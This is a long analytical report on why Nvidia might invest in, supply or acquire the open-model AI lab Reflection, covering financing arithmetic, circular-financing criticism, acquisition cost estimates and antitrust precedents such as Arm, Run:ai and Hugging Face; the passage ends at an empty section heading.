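Nvidia designs its models around its chips. Chris Alexiuk, who works on Nemotron, told The Sequence that it made sense to choose model sizes that fit particular hardware, as Nvidia did with Nemotron 3. Nvidia pretrained the two larger Nemotron 3 models in NVFP4, its own four-bit number format, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info*. At half a byte per parameter, a model the size of Beam would take about 250 gigabytes instead of a terabyte. A company could run it on fewer chips, as long as those chips handle the format well.

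If the best free models worked best on Nvidia chips, customers would have a reason to stay with Nvidia even when another chip cost less. Owning Reflection would let Nvidia tailor models to its chips from the start of training, when such choices matter most. As an investor, Nvidia could only ask Reflection to do this, though Reflection has little reason to refuse while it does all its work on Nvidia hardware.

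The advantage would have limits. Anyone can convert published weights to another format, and makers of rival chips have an incentive to do so for a popular model. Nvidia doesn't always try to tie its software to its hardware. AI Productivity reports that NemoClaw, Nvidia's platform for AI agents, also runs on other companies' chips.

Nvidia might also want to learn from Reflection. Catanzaro's first purpose for Nemotron was to inform the design of future systems, and Reflection's engineers know where a very large reinforcement learning run wastes time. That knowledge would help a chip designer, but large customers routinely share such problems with their suppliers.

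### Adding researchers to Nemotron

Nvidia has money and chips, but its models are not among the best. In a Chinese-language summary of the talks, the news agency Cailianshe says that Nvidia has no frontier model of its own and that unnamed industry insiders think Reflection could help fill the gap (凤凰网, *英伟达加码布局开放AI模型，据悉正洽谈收购Reflection AI*, 2026). Lambert thinks Nemotron has strong people and the right ambition but has not yet achieved its goal.

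Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, blames a shortage of talent. In a podcast that Lambert quotes, Patel says most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest "are split across a hundred different startups." Combining two of the smaller teams is one way to address that. But hiring everyone at Reflection would enlarge the Nemotron team by less than half, and not all of Reflection's employees are researchers.

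Reflection's skills would complement Mistral's on Nemotron 4. Mistral was to help build the base model, and Reflection specializes in the reinforcement learning that comes afterward. Nemotron 4 is also meant for coding and office agents, much the same work as Beam. Any new hires would arrive too late to do much for the first Nemotron 4 model, Super, which Nvidia said on December 1 would come out in early 2027.

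Patel's argument is also a reason for Nvidia to be cautious. Patel says Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's Grok team have all fallen behind the leading Chinese labs at times despite spending more, so a larger team doesn't guarantee keeping up. Reflection's model was not the best American one even in the month it came out.

Still, this motive explains the reported acqui-hire better than any other. Anyone can download Beam, and Nvidia can sell chips to Reflection without owning it, but Nvidia can't get the researchers without hiring them.

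### An American alternative to Chinese models

In July 2026 Huang called for the United States to build its own open AI ecosystem, according to Cailianshe. *Jensen Huang's open-source push signals a fight* (Liang, 2026) describes this as a rare public intervention. Huang also signed an open letter urging the government to support open models instead of restricting them. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 20 other companies had signed, and Nvidia later put the total at over 200 companies and organizations.

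Politicians also want American open models, as the Trump administration's reported hopes for Reflection suggest. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

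If the government adopted the first recommendation, contractors that now use Chinese models would need a substitute, and Reflection has designed its business for such customers. The government has not adopted it so far, and the FT's account of the administration's hopes relies on unnamed sources. Neither the recommendation nor the reported hopes include a promise to buy anything.

Nvidia's own interest is less obvious, because it earns money when an American company runs a Chinese model on its chips. The danger is that Washington might stop companies from doing so before there is a good replacement. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, it warned that restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models could hurt the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. A strong American open model would give companies an alternative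 if Chinese models were restricted. It might also earn Nvidia some goodwill in Washington, where officials decide which chips it may sell abroad, though that is conjecture.

Reflection's success has become less important to Nvidia and the government since October, as other developers have released strong open models. In an early December podcast carried by radio.dk, Lambert said that for the first time an American open-weight model was only about as far behind as the Chinese ones have been. Amazon's new model, Ergo, is among those narrowing the gap, and Thinking Machines and Meta have also released strong models.

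### The case against owning a developer

Nvidia already has a model program about as ambitious as Reflection's, with more people working on it. A $25 billion purchase would cost almost as much as the $26 billion Nvidia has reportedly set aside for open models over several years. Nvidia would get a company whose main product is free and whose main supply of chips is not secure. The coalition already gives Nvidia some of Reflection's help, and an acqui-hire might bring in Reflection's staff for less.

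The bigger risk is to Nvidia's existing business. All seven customers on Ellerbroek's list develop AI models or have a sister company that does. Nvidia already competes with them a little through Nemotron, but if it owned Reflection, it would also bid against them for corporate and government contracts while deciding how many chips they get and at what price. That would give these customers another reason to speed up work on their own chips.

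On the figures above, the seven spend about $151 billion a year with Nvidia, and the purchase would need to bring in $6.7 billion a year in extra sales to pay for itself over five years. If the seven reacted to the deal by buying just 4.4% less from Nvidia, they would cancel out those extra sales.

Nvidia's customers may not react to a deal at all. Many were designing their own chips long before the talks, and they kept buying from Nvidia after it launched Nemotron and invested in their rivals. While chips are scarce, a customer that cuts its order mostly hurts itself. The risk that customers will buy less is greater in a few years, when their own chips may be good enough to replace more of Nvidia's.

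Huang's departure also makes a purchase less likely. Lambert describes open models as one of Huang's "founder-style bets" and expects the generous funding to end while Nvidia concentrates on stability. Buying Reflection for $25 billion would be Nvidia's largest deal, ahead of the roughly $20 billion Groq deal, and would happen under an interim chief executive. That could be one reason for the lack of news since October.

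The December announcements show that Nemotron has survived the change of leadership, at least for now. They are weak evidence about Nvidia's plans for Reflection, because Nvidia must have planned most of them while Huang was still in charge, and continuing an existing program is much less risky than buying a company.

### How to tell the motives apart

Nvidia may have several of these motives at once. The form of any deal and what happens in the year after it would show which mattered most.

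| Motive | Deal that fits it best | What to look for afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Sell more chips | Investment or chip supply | Reflection stays independent and keeps publishing its best weights |
| Depend less on large customers | Similar investments in several labs | Reflection and its customers move to smaller clouds or buy their own machines |
| Tune models to Nvidia hardware | Purchase or acqui-hire | New models use NVFP4 from the start and run poorly on other chips |
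| Add researchers to Nemotron | Acqui-hire | Reflection's staff work on Nemotron, and Beam has no successor |
| Offer an American alternative | Investment, or a purchase that keeps Reflection's name | Government agencies and contractors replace Chinese models with Reflection's |

The share of the money set aside for retaining employees would also help show what Nvidia wants from Reflection. In the Hugging Face deal, retention accounts for at most $1 billion of $12.9 billion, or about 8%, which suggests that Nvidia mainly wanted the platform. A much larger share for Reflection's staff would suggest that it mainly wants the researchers.

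## Investing more or supplying more chips

The FT and Bloomberg both reported that Nvidia might put more money into Reflection or supply it with more computing power. Either option would leave Reflection with its own shareholders, staff and management. The two options overlap, because Reflection spends most of its money renting Nvidia chips.

### What the $800 million bought

Nvidia provided $800 million of the $2 billion that Reflection raised in October 2025, or 40%. Neither company has published the size of Nvidia's stake, which depends on whether the reported $8 billion valuation included the new money. If it did (a post-money valuation), Nvidia got 10% of the company. If it didn't (a pre-money valuation), Reflection was worth $10 billion after the round, and Nvidia got 8%.

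SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025) says Reflection raised the money "on a valuation of $8 billion," which could mean its value before or after the investment. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives $8 billion as the value after that round and $27.5 billion as the value after a $2.5 billion round in March 2026. The $27.5 billion clearly includes the new money, so the $8 billion presumably does too. That makes a 10% stake somewhat more likely, though Sacra may have repeated the figure in the press.

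Sacra also treats the 2026 round as closed, which Reuters' account of Laskin's CNBC interview contradicts. If it did close, at $25 billion pre-money, existing shareholders kept 25/27.5, or about 91%, of the company. A 10% stake would become 9.1% and an 8% stake 7.3%, unless Nvidia bought some of the new shares.

It is unclear whether Nvidia bought more shares in 2026. Keeping its percentage unchanged would have cost $250 million or $200 million, depending on its starting stake. The table assumes that Nvidia bought nothing in 2026 and that Reflection issued no other shares, such as new stock for employees. Its last two rows add a hypothetical $2 billion investment at a pre-money valuation of $30 billion. Nobody has reported an amount or a price for a new investment.

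| | If $8 billion was post-money | If $8 billion was pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's stake after October 2025 | 10% | 8% |
| Stake after the 2026 round | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Value at $27.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Stake after investing $2 billion more | 14.8% | 13.1% |
| Value at $32 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.2 billion |

In the hypothetical deal, $2 billion buys 6.25% of a company worth $32 billion, and Nvidia's existing stake falls to 30/32 of its former percentage. Nvidia would still be far from control. To own half of Reflection by buying only new shares at this price, it would need to invest about $25 billion, roughly the valuation Reflection was seeking in the spring.

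On paper, Nvidia's shares in Reflection are worth 2.5 to 3.1 times what it paid if the 2026 round closed, and about what it paid if the round did not. Reflection's valuation has also risen very fast for a company that had released no large model. It was valued at $545 million in its previous round, according to Dunya News' *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI raises $2 billion in funding*, and at almost 15 times that in October 2025.

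### Rights that come with the shares

Investors in startups usually negotiate rights well beyond those that come with their ownership stake. Nvidia's rights in Reflection are not public. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Reflection on the round, calls Nvidia the lead investor, but Palazzolo says Nvidia avoided that title. The title could matter because a lead investor normally negotiates the terms and often gets a board seat.

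A board seat would give Nvidia a vote on budgets, large contracts and the choice of chief executive. It would also let Nvidia see Reflection's plans while its own Nemotron team works on similar models. Other investors might therefore prefer that Nvidia have only an observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote.

Vetoes can give a small shareholder a lot of power. Startups often need separate approval from the investors in a particular funding round before they sell the company or issue shares that rank ahead of existing ones. Nvidia owns less than a tenth of Reflection, but it bought 40% of the shares in the October 2025 round. If a sale needs approval from the holders of more than half of that round's shares, Nvidia could block it with the support of investors holding another 10%.

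Information rights usually cover regular accounts and an annual budget. Nvidia would see from these when Reflection needs money, which is useful to an investor and even more so to a possible buyer.

A right of first refusal lets its holder match another buyer's offer. In startups it normally applies when a founder or employee sells shares, but a large company that invests in a startup may ask for a similar right over a sale of the whole business. Suppose Nvidia had such a right and its rival AMD offered $20 billion for Reflection. Nvidia could buy the company on the same terms, so AMD might not spend months preparing an offer. AMD does compete for stakes in AI startups. Palazzolo reports that it was in talks to invest in Humans& alongside Nvidia.

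A promise to use only its chips may be worth more to Nvidia than any of these. When Nvidia agreed to back a data center campus for OpenAI in Ohio, OpenAI promised that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). A similar promise from Reflection would prevent what Nvidia has most reason to fear, a move to another company's hardware.

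### Four ways to supply compute

Nvidia could pay for new shares with chips. At its current profit margin, $1 billion of chips costs Nvidia about $250 million to make. At a $30 billion pre-money valuation, those chips would buy 3.2% of Reflection. Nvidia would be getting the shares at a 75% discount only if it could not have sold the chips to anyone else. While chips are scarce, it would give up $1 billion in cash from another customer. Reflection would also need buildings and power for the chips, since it rents its computing from companies that already have both.

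Under a lease, Nvidia or a finance company would own the chips and Reflection would pay to use them. If $1 billion of chips were worth nothing after four years and the owner wanted 8% interest, the rent would be about $24 million a month. Reflection would avoid paying for the chips upfront, and the owner would take the risk that newer chips make the old ones hard to rent out again.

Nvidia could instead guarantee one of Reflection's cloud contracts, agreeing to pay the provider if Reflection does not. Nvidia would spend nothing at signing, and a lender hesitant to finance a data center for a young company with little revenue could rely on Nvidia's credit. If Reflection had a 20% chance of defaulting on a $1 billion contract, and the provider could recover half the money by finding another tenant, Nvidia's expected loss would be $100 million. Nvidia could lose the full $1 billion if the provider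 found no other tenant.

The last option is for Nvidia to pay a cloud company for capacity and let Reflection use it. This might be the quickest, because no one would have to build anything and Nvidia already rents a great deal of cloud computing for its own research. It could give Reflection some of that capacity at a low price or in exchange for shares.

| Arrangement | What Nvidia provides | What Nvidia could lose |
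|---|---|---|
| Chips for equity | Hardware | The value of the shares |
| Lease | Use of hardware that it or a finance company owns | Rent, and the chips' resale value |
| Guarantee | A promise to pay if Reflection defaults | Up to the full contract |
| Prepaid capacity | Cloud computing it has already paid for | The cost of that capacity |

Compute is Reflection's largest expense, so $1 billion of compute is almost as good as $1 billion in cash. Cash is more flexible than credits for Nvidia chips because Reflection could also use it to hire people, buy data or switch away from Nvidia's hardware.

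### Following a dollar around the circle

Most of the money in a new investment would move through three companies. The example below uses Reflection's annual compute bill of about $2.1 billion and the assumed payroll of $115 million, and assumes that cloud providers spend 60% of their revenue on Nvidia equipment.

1. Nvidia pays Reflection $1 for new shares.
2. Reflection spends 5 cents on staff and pays 95 cents to a cloud provider.
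3. The provider spends 57 cents of that on Nvidia equipment and the rest on power, buildings, interest and other costs, including its own profit.
4. Nvidia spends 14 cents making the equipment and keeps 43 cents.

Nvidia pays $1 for the shares and earns 43 cents of gross profit, so their net cost is 57 cents before tax and other expenses. It also reports 57 cents of revenue that was originally its own money.

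That calculation works only if the investment leads to a sale that would not have happened otherwise. Reflection's payments to SpaceX are a poor example, because SpaceX could rent the same machines to someone else. The Nebius contract is more likely to have led to a new order because it is for Nvidia's newest chips, though another customer might have bought them.

The order of events is also usually different. A cloud provider borrows money, buys the chips and repays the loan with the rent it collects. Lenders will not normally finance the whole purchase, and Parekh (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* that Nvidia's investments in cloud companies help cover the rest. If a lender puts up 80% of a $1 billion chip purchase, a $200 million investment from Nvidia can complete it. Nvidia then makes about $750 million in gross profit on the $1 billion sale. This is much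 more profitable than the Reflection example, but it leaves the customer heavily in debt.

### The criticism of circular financing

One objection is that Nvidia's sales may overstate how much customers want its chips. If Nvidia pays too much for a customer's shares, the excess is in effect a discount on the chips. For example, if it paid $2 billion for Reflection shares worth $1.5 billion, it would have given Reflection a $500 million rebate while reporting sales at full price. Investors who looked only at revenue would not see the discount.

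Reflection is too small to distort Nvidia's results by itself. On the assumptions above, a $2 billion investment would return about $1.1 billion in chip sales. Even if all of those sales fell in one quarter, they would be about 1% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026.

The total across all such deals is much larger. Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, mainly in young startups, and has warned shareholders that it may never earn a return on them. Its private holdings then nearly doubled in value within months, from $22.3 billion to $43.4 billion. According to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026), Nvidia disclosed with its November results that its guarantees had reached $118 billion, up from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier.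 The Ohio campus accounts for $105 billion of that, or 89%.

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for companies that widen the market for its chips. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out AI chips. The article breaks the total down into more than $7 billion of investments and, as of July, as much as $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, including promises to buy capacity.

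A more serious objection is that Nvidia could lose money on its investments just as its main business shrank. If demand for AI fell, startups would stop paying cloud companies, Nvidia's shares in both would lose value, lenders would call on the guarantees, and customers would order fewer chips.

### Nvidia's reply

Kress says Nvidia could have to pay at most $118 billion, and only if partners defaulted and certain conditions were met. At the November earnings call, she added that the OpenAI guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and compute purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News. She called this a clarification of existing terms and said Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance.

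Huang answered in October that demand from neoclouds was "off the charts" (Dina, 2026, *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'*). If so, the cloud companies would have little trouble finding tenants, and Nvidia would rarely have to pay. But this demand is part of what critics question, because Nvidia helps pay for it.

Kress's reply is better because it addresses how Nvidia could lose money. The conditions protect Nvidia from paying for data centers that never get built. They protect it less if a data center is finished but its tenant runs out of money, which is the more likely problem with a company like Reflection.

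Nvidia can afford to lose money on some of its customers. It made $65.3 billion in net income in the October quarter, so paying out every guarantee in full would cost less than two quarters' profit at that rate. If Nvidia invested another $2 billion in Reflection, guaranteed the $1 billion Nebius contract, and then lost all of it along with the original $800 million, the $3.8 billion loss would equal less than six days' profit. The case against the deal therefore has to rest on whether Reflection is a good use of the money, or on the combined effect of similar deals with dozens of customers.

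### What the fall in AI shares changes

AI shares have fallen sharply since the talks became public. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Technology shares fell again on December 4.

Reflection has no public share price, but investors in a new round would compare it with publicly traded companies. A lower valuation would let Nvidia buy a much larger stake for the same money. The table again assumes that the 2026 round closed without Nvidia.

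| Pre-money valuation | What $2 billion would buy | Nvidia's total stake |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 6.3% | 13.1% to 14.8% |
| $15 billion | 11.8% | 18.2% to 19.8% |
| $8 billion | 20% | 25.8% to 27.3% |

Nvidia might get slightly less than this. Startup investors often have a right to extra shares if the company later sells stock for less than they paid. Anyone who invested at a $25 billion valuation might therefore gain shares in a cheaper round, which would dilute other holdings, including Nvidia's older stake.

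Reflection has good reason to resist such a low price, because it would dilute the founders' stakes and make employees' stock less valuable when bigger laboratories want to hire them. The company could avoid agreeing on a price now by issuing a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares at a price set in a later round, or by accepting compute without a new valuation.

The market's fall also makes an Nvidia guarantee more useful. Parekh reports that CoreWeave's bond yields rose above 15% in October and that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and another cloud company, IREN, fell by 15% to 20% in a week. At 15%, interest on $1 billion of debt is $150 million a year, about half the annual revenue from Reflection's contract with Nebius. Cloud companies facing such rates will prefer tenants whose bills Nvidia has promised to cover.

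Nvidia's willingness is harder to judge. In October, when Huang was still in charge, it was in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud whose stock market listing had failed, so weak markets did not deter it then. Kress seems more cautious. Technopolis News cites reports that she had resisted Huang's most ambitious deals and cut the OpenAI guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. But Nvidia's business has held up, and it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to roughly 75%, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Kerravala thinks the company has shown that it can operate without its founder, but not who will set its direction.

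A small supply agreement is probably the easiest deal for Nvidia and Reflection to reach in these conditions. The companies would not have to agree on what Reflection is worth, and Kress could approve the deal without committing the next chief executive to much. A large investment at a valuation of $25 billion or more looks less likely than it did in October, because Nvidia would have to pay a pre-sell-off price for a company that probably needs the money more now.

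## Buying the whole company

In a full purchase, Nvidia would buy out all the other shareholders and get everything Reflection has, including its contracts. This would cost more than any other form of deal and give antitrust authorities the most to object to. Nobody has reported a price, so the best available guide is what investors have paid for Reflection's shares or what Reflection has asked them to pay.

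### What it might cost

If the 2026 round closed in full, Reflection was worth $27.5 billion afterward. Nvidia would already own roughly 7% to 9% of the company, so it would have to pay the other shareholders about $25 billion. That is almost twice the price of Hugging Face and a quarter more than the Groq deal. Nvidia could afford it, since it earned that much in about five weeks of its October quarter.

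The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting point.

| Starting point | Value of Reflection | Cost of the other holders' shares |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 round, if no later round closed | $8 billion to $10 billion | $7.2 billion to $9.2 billion |
| 2026 round, less 25% for the fall in chip shares | $20.6 billion | $18.8 billion to $19.1 billion |
| 2026 round, closed in full | $27.5 billion | $25.0 billion to $25.5 billion |

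The middle row is a crude estimate, because an index of large chipmakers may be a poor guide to a startup's value. Buyers also usually pay more than the last price to persuade shareholders to sell. Every 10% Nvidia added to the $27.5 billion would cost another $2.5 billion.

An offer of $27.5 billion would suit some shareholders better than others. Investors who bought in early 2025, when Reflection was valued at $545 million, would make roughly 35 times their money, even after dilution from later rounds. Those who bought in 2026 would only break even, so they have the most reason to hold out for a higher price.

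The 2026 investors may also be the best protected against a low price. Startup investors can usually choose to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. If Nvidia valued Reflection at $15 billion, the 2026 investors' 9.1% would be worth about $1.4 billion. If they have that right, they could take back their $2.5 billion instead, and the founders, employees and earlier investors would share $12.5 billion rather than about $13.6 billion. Reflection has not published its terms.

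### What could raise or lower the price

Reflection's asking price rose before it had a large model to show. *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25B in massive funding showdown* (Poddar, 2026) reports that the $25 billion target in March was up from earlier expectations of more than $20 billion. Expectations were still high the day before Beam's announcement, when *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up the AI race* (Olson, 2026) presented the model as a challenge to both China and the American AI giants. Beam made Reflection a proven developer but not a leader, since Meta released a stronger American open model ten days after the announcement.

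Investors were eager to fund AI coding companies at least until the end of October. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was "seriously considering" raising money at a valuation of $70 billion to $80 billion, up from $48 billion in September, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Reflection's founders could point to that valuation in a negotiation. But Cognition sells a finished product, while Reflection gives its main product away, and part of the fall in AI shares came after that report.

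A rival bidder would push the price up, but none has appeared in public. AMD is a plausible bidder. 鲍 reports in *美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that AMD has agreements worth billions of dollars with AI labs and cloud companies. It would also face a weaker antitrust objection than Nvidia, because fewer of Reflection's competitors depend on AMD's chips. The sellers might accept a lower price from AMD for a quicker and more certain sale.

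In March, JPMorgan Chase was discussing an investment in Reflection through its Security and Resiliency Initiative, according to Shopifreaks' *Reflection seeks $2.5B raise at $25B valuation* (2026). If that money or similar funding is still available, Reflection can turn down a low offer.

### What Nvidia would take on

When a buyer acquires a company's shares, the company normally keeps its contracts. Reflection's two compute contracts, with SpaceX and Nebius, would cost about $6.3 billion from January 2027 through 2029. If Reflection gave notice to end the SpaceX contract and paid Nebius in full, it would owe about $1.3 billion.

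Nvidia would have little reason to subtract all of that from its offer, because it would get computing power it could use to train Nemotron. The contracts should lower the price only by the amount Reflection pays above the market rate, and it may be paying less than that rate while chips are scarce. The contracts' bigger weakness is that SpaceX can also end them by giving notice. Nvidia would also, oddly, be renting back chips it had sold to SpaceX.

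Reflection may have a larger obligation in South Korea where, according to Shopifreaks, it has committed several billion dollars to building Korean-language models. Shopifreaks is a minor source, and a binding commitment of that size would have exceeded all the money Reflection was known to have raised by then. The figure is more likely the total cost of a project with partners, but a buyer would want to read the contract before making an offer.

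Nvidia would also have to plan for the months between signing and closing, since it expects the Hugging Face purchase to take up to ten months. Ten months of Reflection's compute contracts would cost $1.7 billion. If Reflection's 2026 funding round never closed, it could run out of money while regulators were still reviewing the deal. Nvidia could lend Reflection more money, but could not run the company until regulators cleared the purchase.

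Reflection's shareholders might want compensation if the deal failed, since a year of uncertainty could drive away staff and customers. When Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022, the seller, SoftBank, kept $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance. The same percentage of a $25 billion purchase would be about $780 million.

### Would Nvidia favor its own lab?

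The main competition objection is foreclosure: Nvidia supplies chips to Reflection's rivals and could treat them worse once it owned Reflection. For the objection to succeed, each of these steps has to hold:

1. Reflection's rivals depend on Nvidia. The Washington Examiner's *FTC clears $5 billion Nvidia-Intel deal despite antitrust concerns* puts Nvidia's share of data center graphics processors (GPUs) at 85% to 95%. Its share of all AI chips is lower, because Google and Amazon design chips that are not GPUs.
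2. Nvidia can put those rivals at a disadvantage. It could deliver new chips to Reflection first, charge others more, show Reflection its designs early, or pass on confidential information.
3. The rivals cannot switch suppliers quickly enough to avoid the harm.
4. Nvidia gains more through Reflection than it loses in chip sales and goodwill.
5. Customers end up with worse or more expensive AI models.

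The fourth step is the hardest to establish. Suppose Nvidia refuses to sell a lab $1 billion of chips, the lab loses $500 million of business as a result, and Reflection wins a fifth of that business. At a 75% margin, Nvidia gives up $750 million in profit so that Reflection can gain $100 million in sales, which makes no sense.

In a shortage, another customer buys the same chips at the same price, so Nvidia loses nothing immediately and Reflection still gets its $100 million. The foreclosure argument is therefore much stronger while chips are scarce.

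Nvidia would also find it hard to target Reflection's competitors. Many small labs rent their chips, so Nvidia would have to influence the cloud providers that serve them. The largest developers buy directly, but they would notice a worse deal and are already designing their own chips. Nvidia also owns shares in some of these competitors. Its reported $30 billion investment in OpenAI is larger than the likely price of Reflection, so hurting OpenAI to help Reflection would make little sense.

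The more credible danger is that Nvidia would misuse confidential information, because it would lose no sales unless somebody found out. A lab preparing a large training run has to tell its supplier how many chips it needs and when, and may ask Nvidia's engineers for help with its software. If Nvidia shared those details, Reflection could work out roughly when a competitor's next model would arrive and how large it might be.

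Nvidia already has some of these temptations because of its Nemotron models, so reviewers would have to explain what owning Reflection adds. Nvidia would probably gain a business with paying customers and have a $25 billion purchase price to recover, whereas it gives Nemotron away to help sell chips.

According to 鲍, US officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The question is still open, but it bears directly on the second step, because a finding that Nvidia did so would be evidence that it uses scarce chips as leverage.

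### The overlap between Nemotron and Beam

Nvidia and Reflection both publish large American open-weight models for coding and agent work. A purchase would end any competition between them, and Nvidia might decide it needs only one model family.

How serious that is depends on which other models count as substitutes. US authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, they presume harm if a deal raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800.

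If seven American developers of open models (Nvidia, Reflection, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Arcee and Thinking Machines) had equal shares, the index would be 1,429, and combining two of them would raise it by 408 to 1,837, just over the threshold. Including four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba), also with equal shares, would lower the index after the deal to 1,074, well below the threshold.

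Assuming equal shares probably overstates the problem, because Beam is new. If Nvidia had 20% of the market and Reflection 2%, the index would rise by 80 points, too little to trigger the presumption. It is also unclear how to measure shares of a free product, since downloads, paid use and the amount of text a model processes could each give a different ranking.

### How Nvidia could answer

Nvidia's easiest antitrust defense is that customers have many open models to choose from, and that nobody can take back weights that are already public. This argument works well for companies that are free to use DeepSeek or Kimi, but less well for government contractors that avoid Chinese models, who are the customers Reflection wants. It would also be awkward for Nvidia to tell politicians that America badly needs Reflection and then tell antitrust officials that Reflection is easy to replace.

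Nvidia could also argue that its chip business depends on its customers' trust. A small fall in orders from its seven largest customers would indeed wipe out the extra sales needed to justify the purchase. But the need for trust protects large customers better than small ones. A startup that gets its chips three months late may not be able to prove why, and has far less power than Meta to retaliate.

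The most attractive argument for a full purchase is that Nvidia's money and engineers would turn Reflection into a stronger competitor to both Chinese labs and closed American ones. Antitrust authorities usually discount a benefit if the companies could achieve it without merging. Nvidia can already provide money and chips as an investor, and the two companies work together in the Nemotron Coalition. Nvidia would therefore need to show a benefit that requires common ownership, such as pooling private training data and code that neither company would otherwise share.

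### How earlier reviews went

Nvidia's record with regulators includes one major defeat and several approvals.

| Deal | What happened | Resemblance to a Reflection purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, $40 billion | Nvidia gave up in 2022 after the US sued | Similar fears about favoritism and rivals' secrets, but Arm was much harder to replace |
| Run:ai, software for managing AI chips | EU cleared it without conditions in 2024 | A dominant chipmaker bought a small company with alternatives |
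| Intel, $5 billion of shares | US cleared it in 2025 | Little, because Nvidia bought only a small stake |

Arm licenses chip designs to many companies, including many that compete with Nvidia. In December 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust authorities, sued to stop the deal. It argued that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken those competitors and could see confidential information they gave Arm. No court ruled on the deal. Nvidia terminated it, as the title of the FTC's *Statement Regarding Termination of Nvidia Corp.’s Attempted Acquisition of Arm Ltd* shows, although the Washington Examiner says the FTC blocked it.

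The same two fears would come up with Reflection. Buying Arm would have given Nvidia control of designs its rivals needed. Nobody needs Reflection's models in the same way, but Nvidia already controls an essential product, its chips, and owning Reflection would give it a new reason to misuse that control. The FTC sued over the Arm deal even though Nvidia had promised to keep licensing Arm's designs openly, so a similar promise about Reflection might not be enough.

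Run:ai is the more encouraging precedent for Nvidia. The European Commission concluded that Nvidia probably dominated the supply of data center GPUs, but that customers would still have good alternatives to Run:ai's software. The same reasoning could apply to Reflection if the Commission counted Chinese models as alternatives. But Run:ai was a far smaller purchase and did not compete with Nvidia's customers. Nvidia went to the EU's General Court to challenge the Commission's right to review the deal, even though the Commission had approved it.

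The Intel clearance is weak evidence that the FTC would let Nvidia buy Reflection. The FTC gave no reasons, and Nvidia got less than 5% of Intel, in which the US government had just taken a 10% stake. The clearance is more relevant to whether Nvidia could invest in Reflection again.

### What reviewers have asked about Hugging Face

The pending Hugging Face purchase is the best current guide to how US antitrust authorities would treat a bid for Reflection. The Justice Department is asking whether that deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to two people who spoke to Reuters. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect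 AI Rivals* (2026).

方 (2026) reports in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that by October 29 the Justice Department had not announced a challenge or a second request, which is a demand for more documents that prolongs a review. Questions about a $12.9 billion purchase are routine, so the inquiry alone does not suggest that the department plans to stop the deal.

Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that the review also overlaps with a years-long investigation of Nvidia's wider conduct. Stan reports that the investigation covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured chip buyers. 鲍 adds that officials have examined the purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Investigators who already have documents on how Nvidia allocates chips would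 be well prepared to test a foreclosure argument about Reflection.

According to MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open and neutral between chipmakers is likely to be central to the US and EU reviews. In a review of the Reflection deal, that neutrality would matter less than whether Nvidia treated other labs equally. Each deal would also make the other harder to clear, because Nvidia would own both the site where developers find models and another of the companies whose models compete there. That would give it a reason to promote Beam over its rivals.

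Politics could help Nvidia. The administration reportedly wants Reflection to succeed, and when asked about Hugging Face, the Justice Department said it would keep prioritizing the advancement of AI. Dunya News reports that 1789 Capital, an investment firm backed by Donald Trump Jr., owns shares in Reflection, so the firm would profit from a sale at a high price. But the investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under Trump. 鲍 finds no sign that Trump is directly involved in it.

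### Reviews outside the United States

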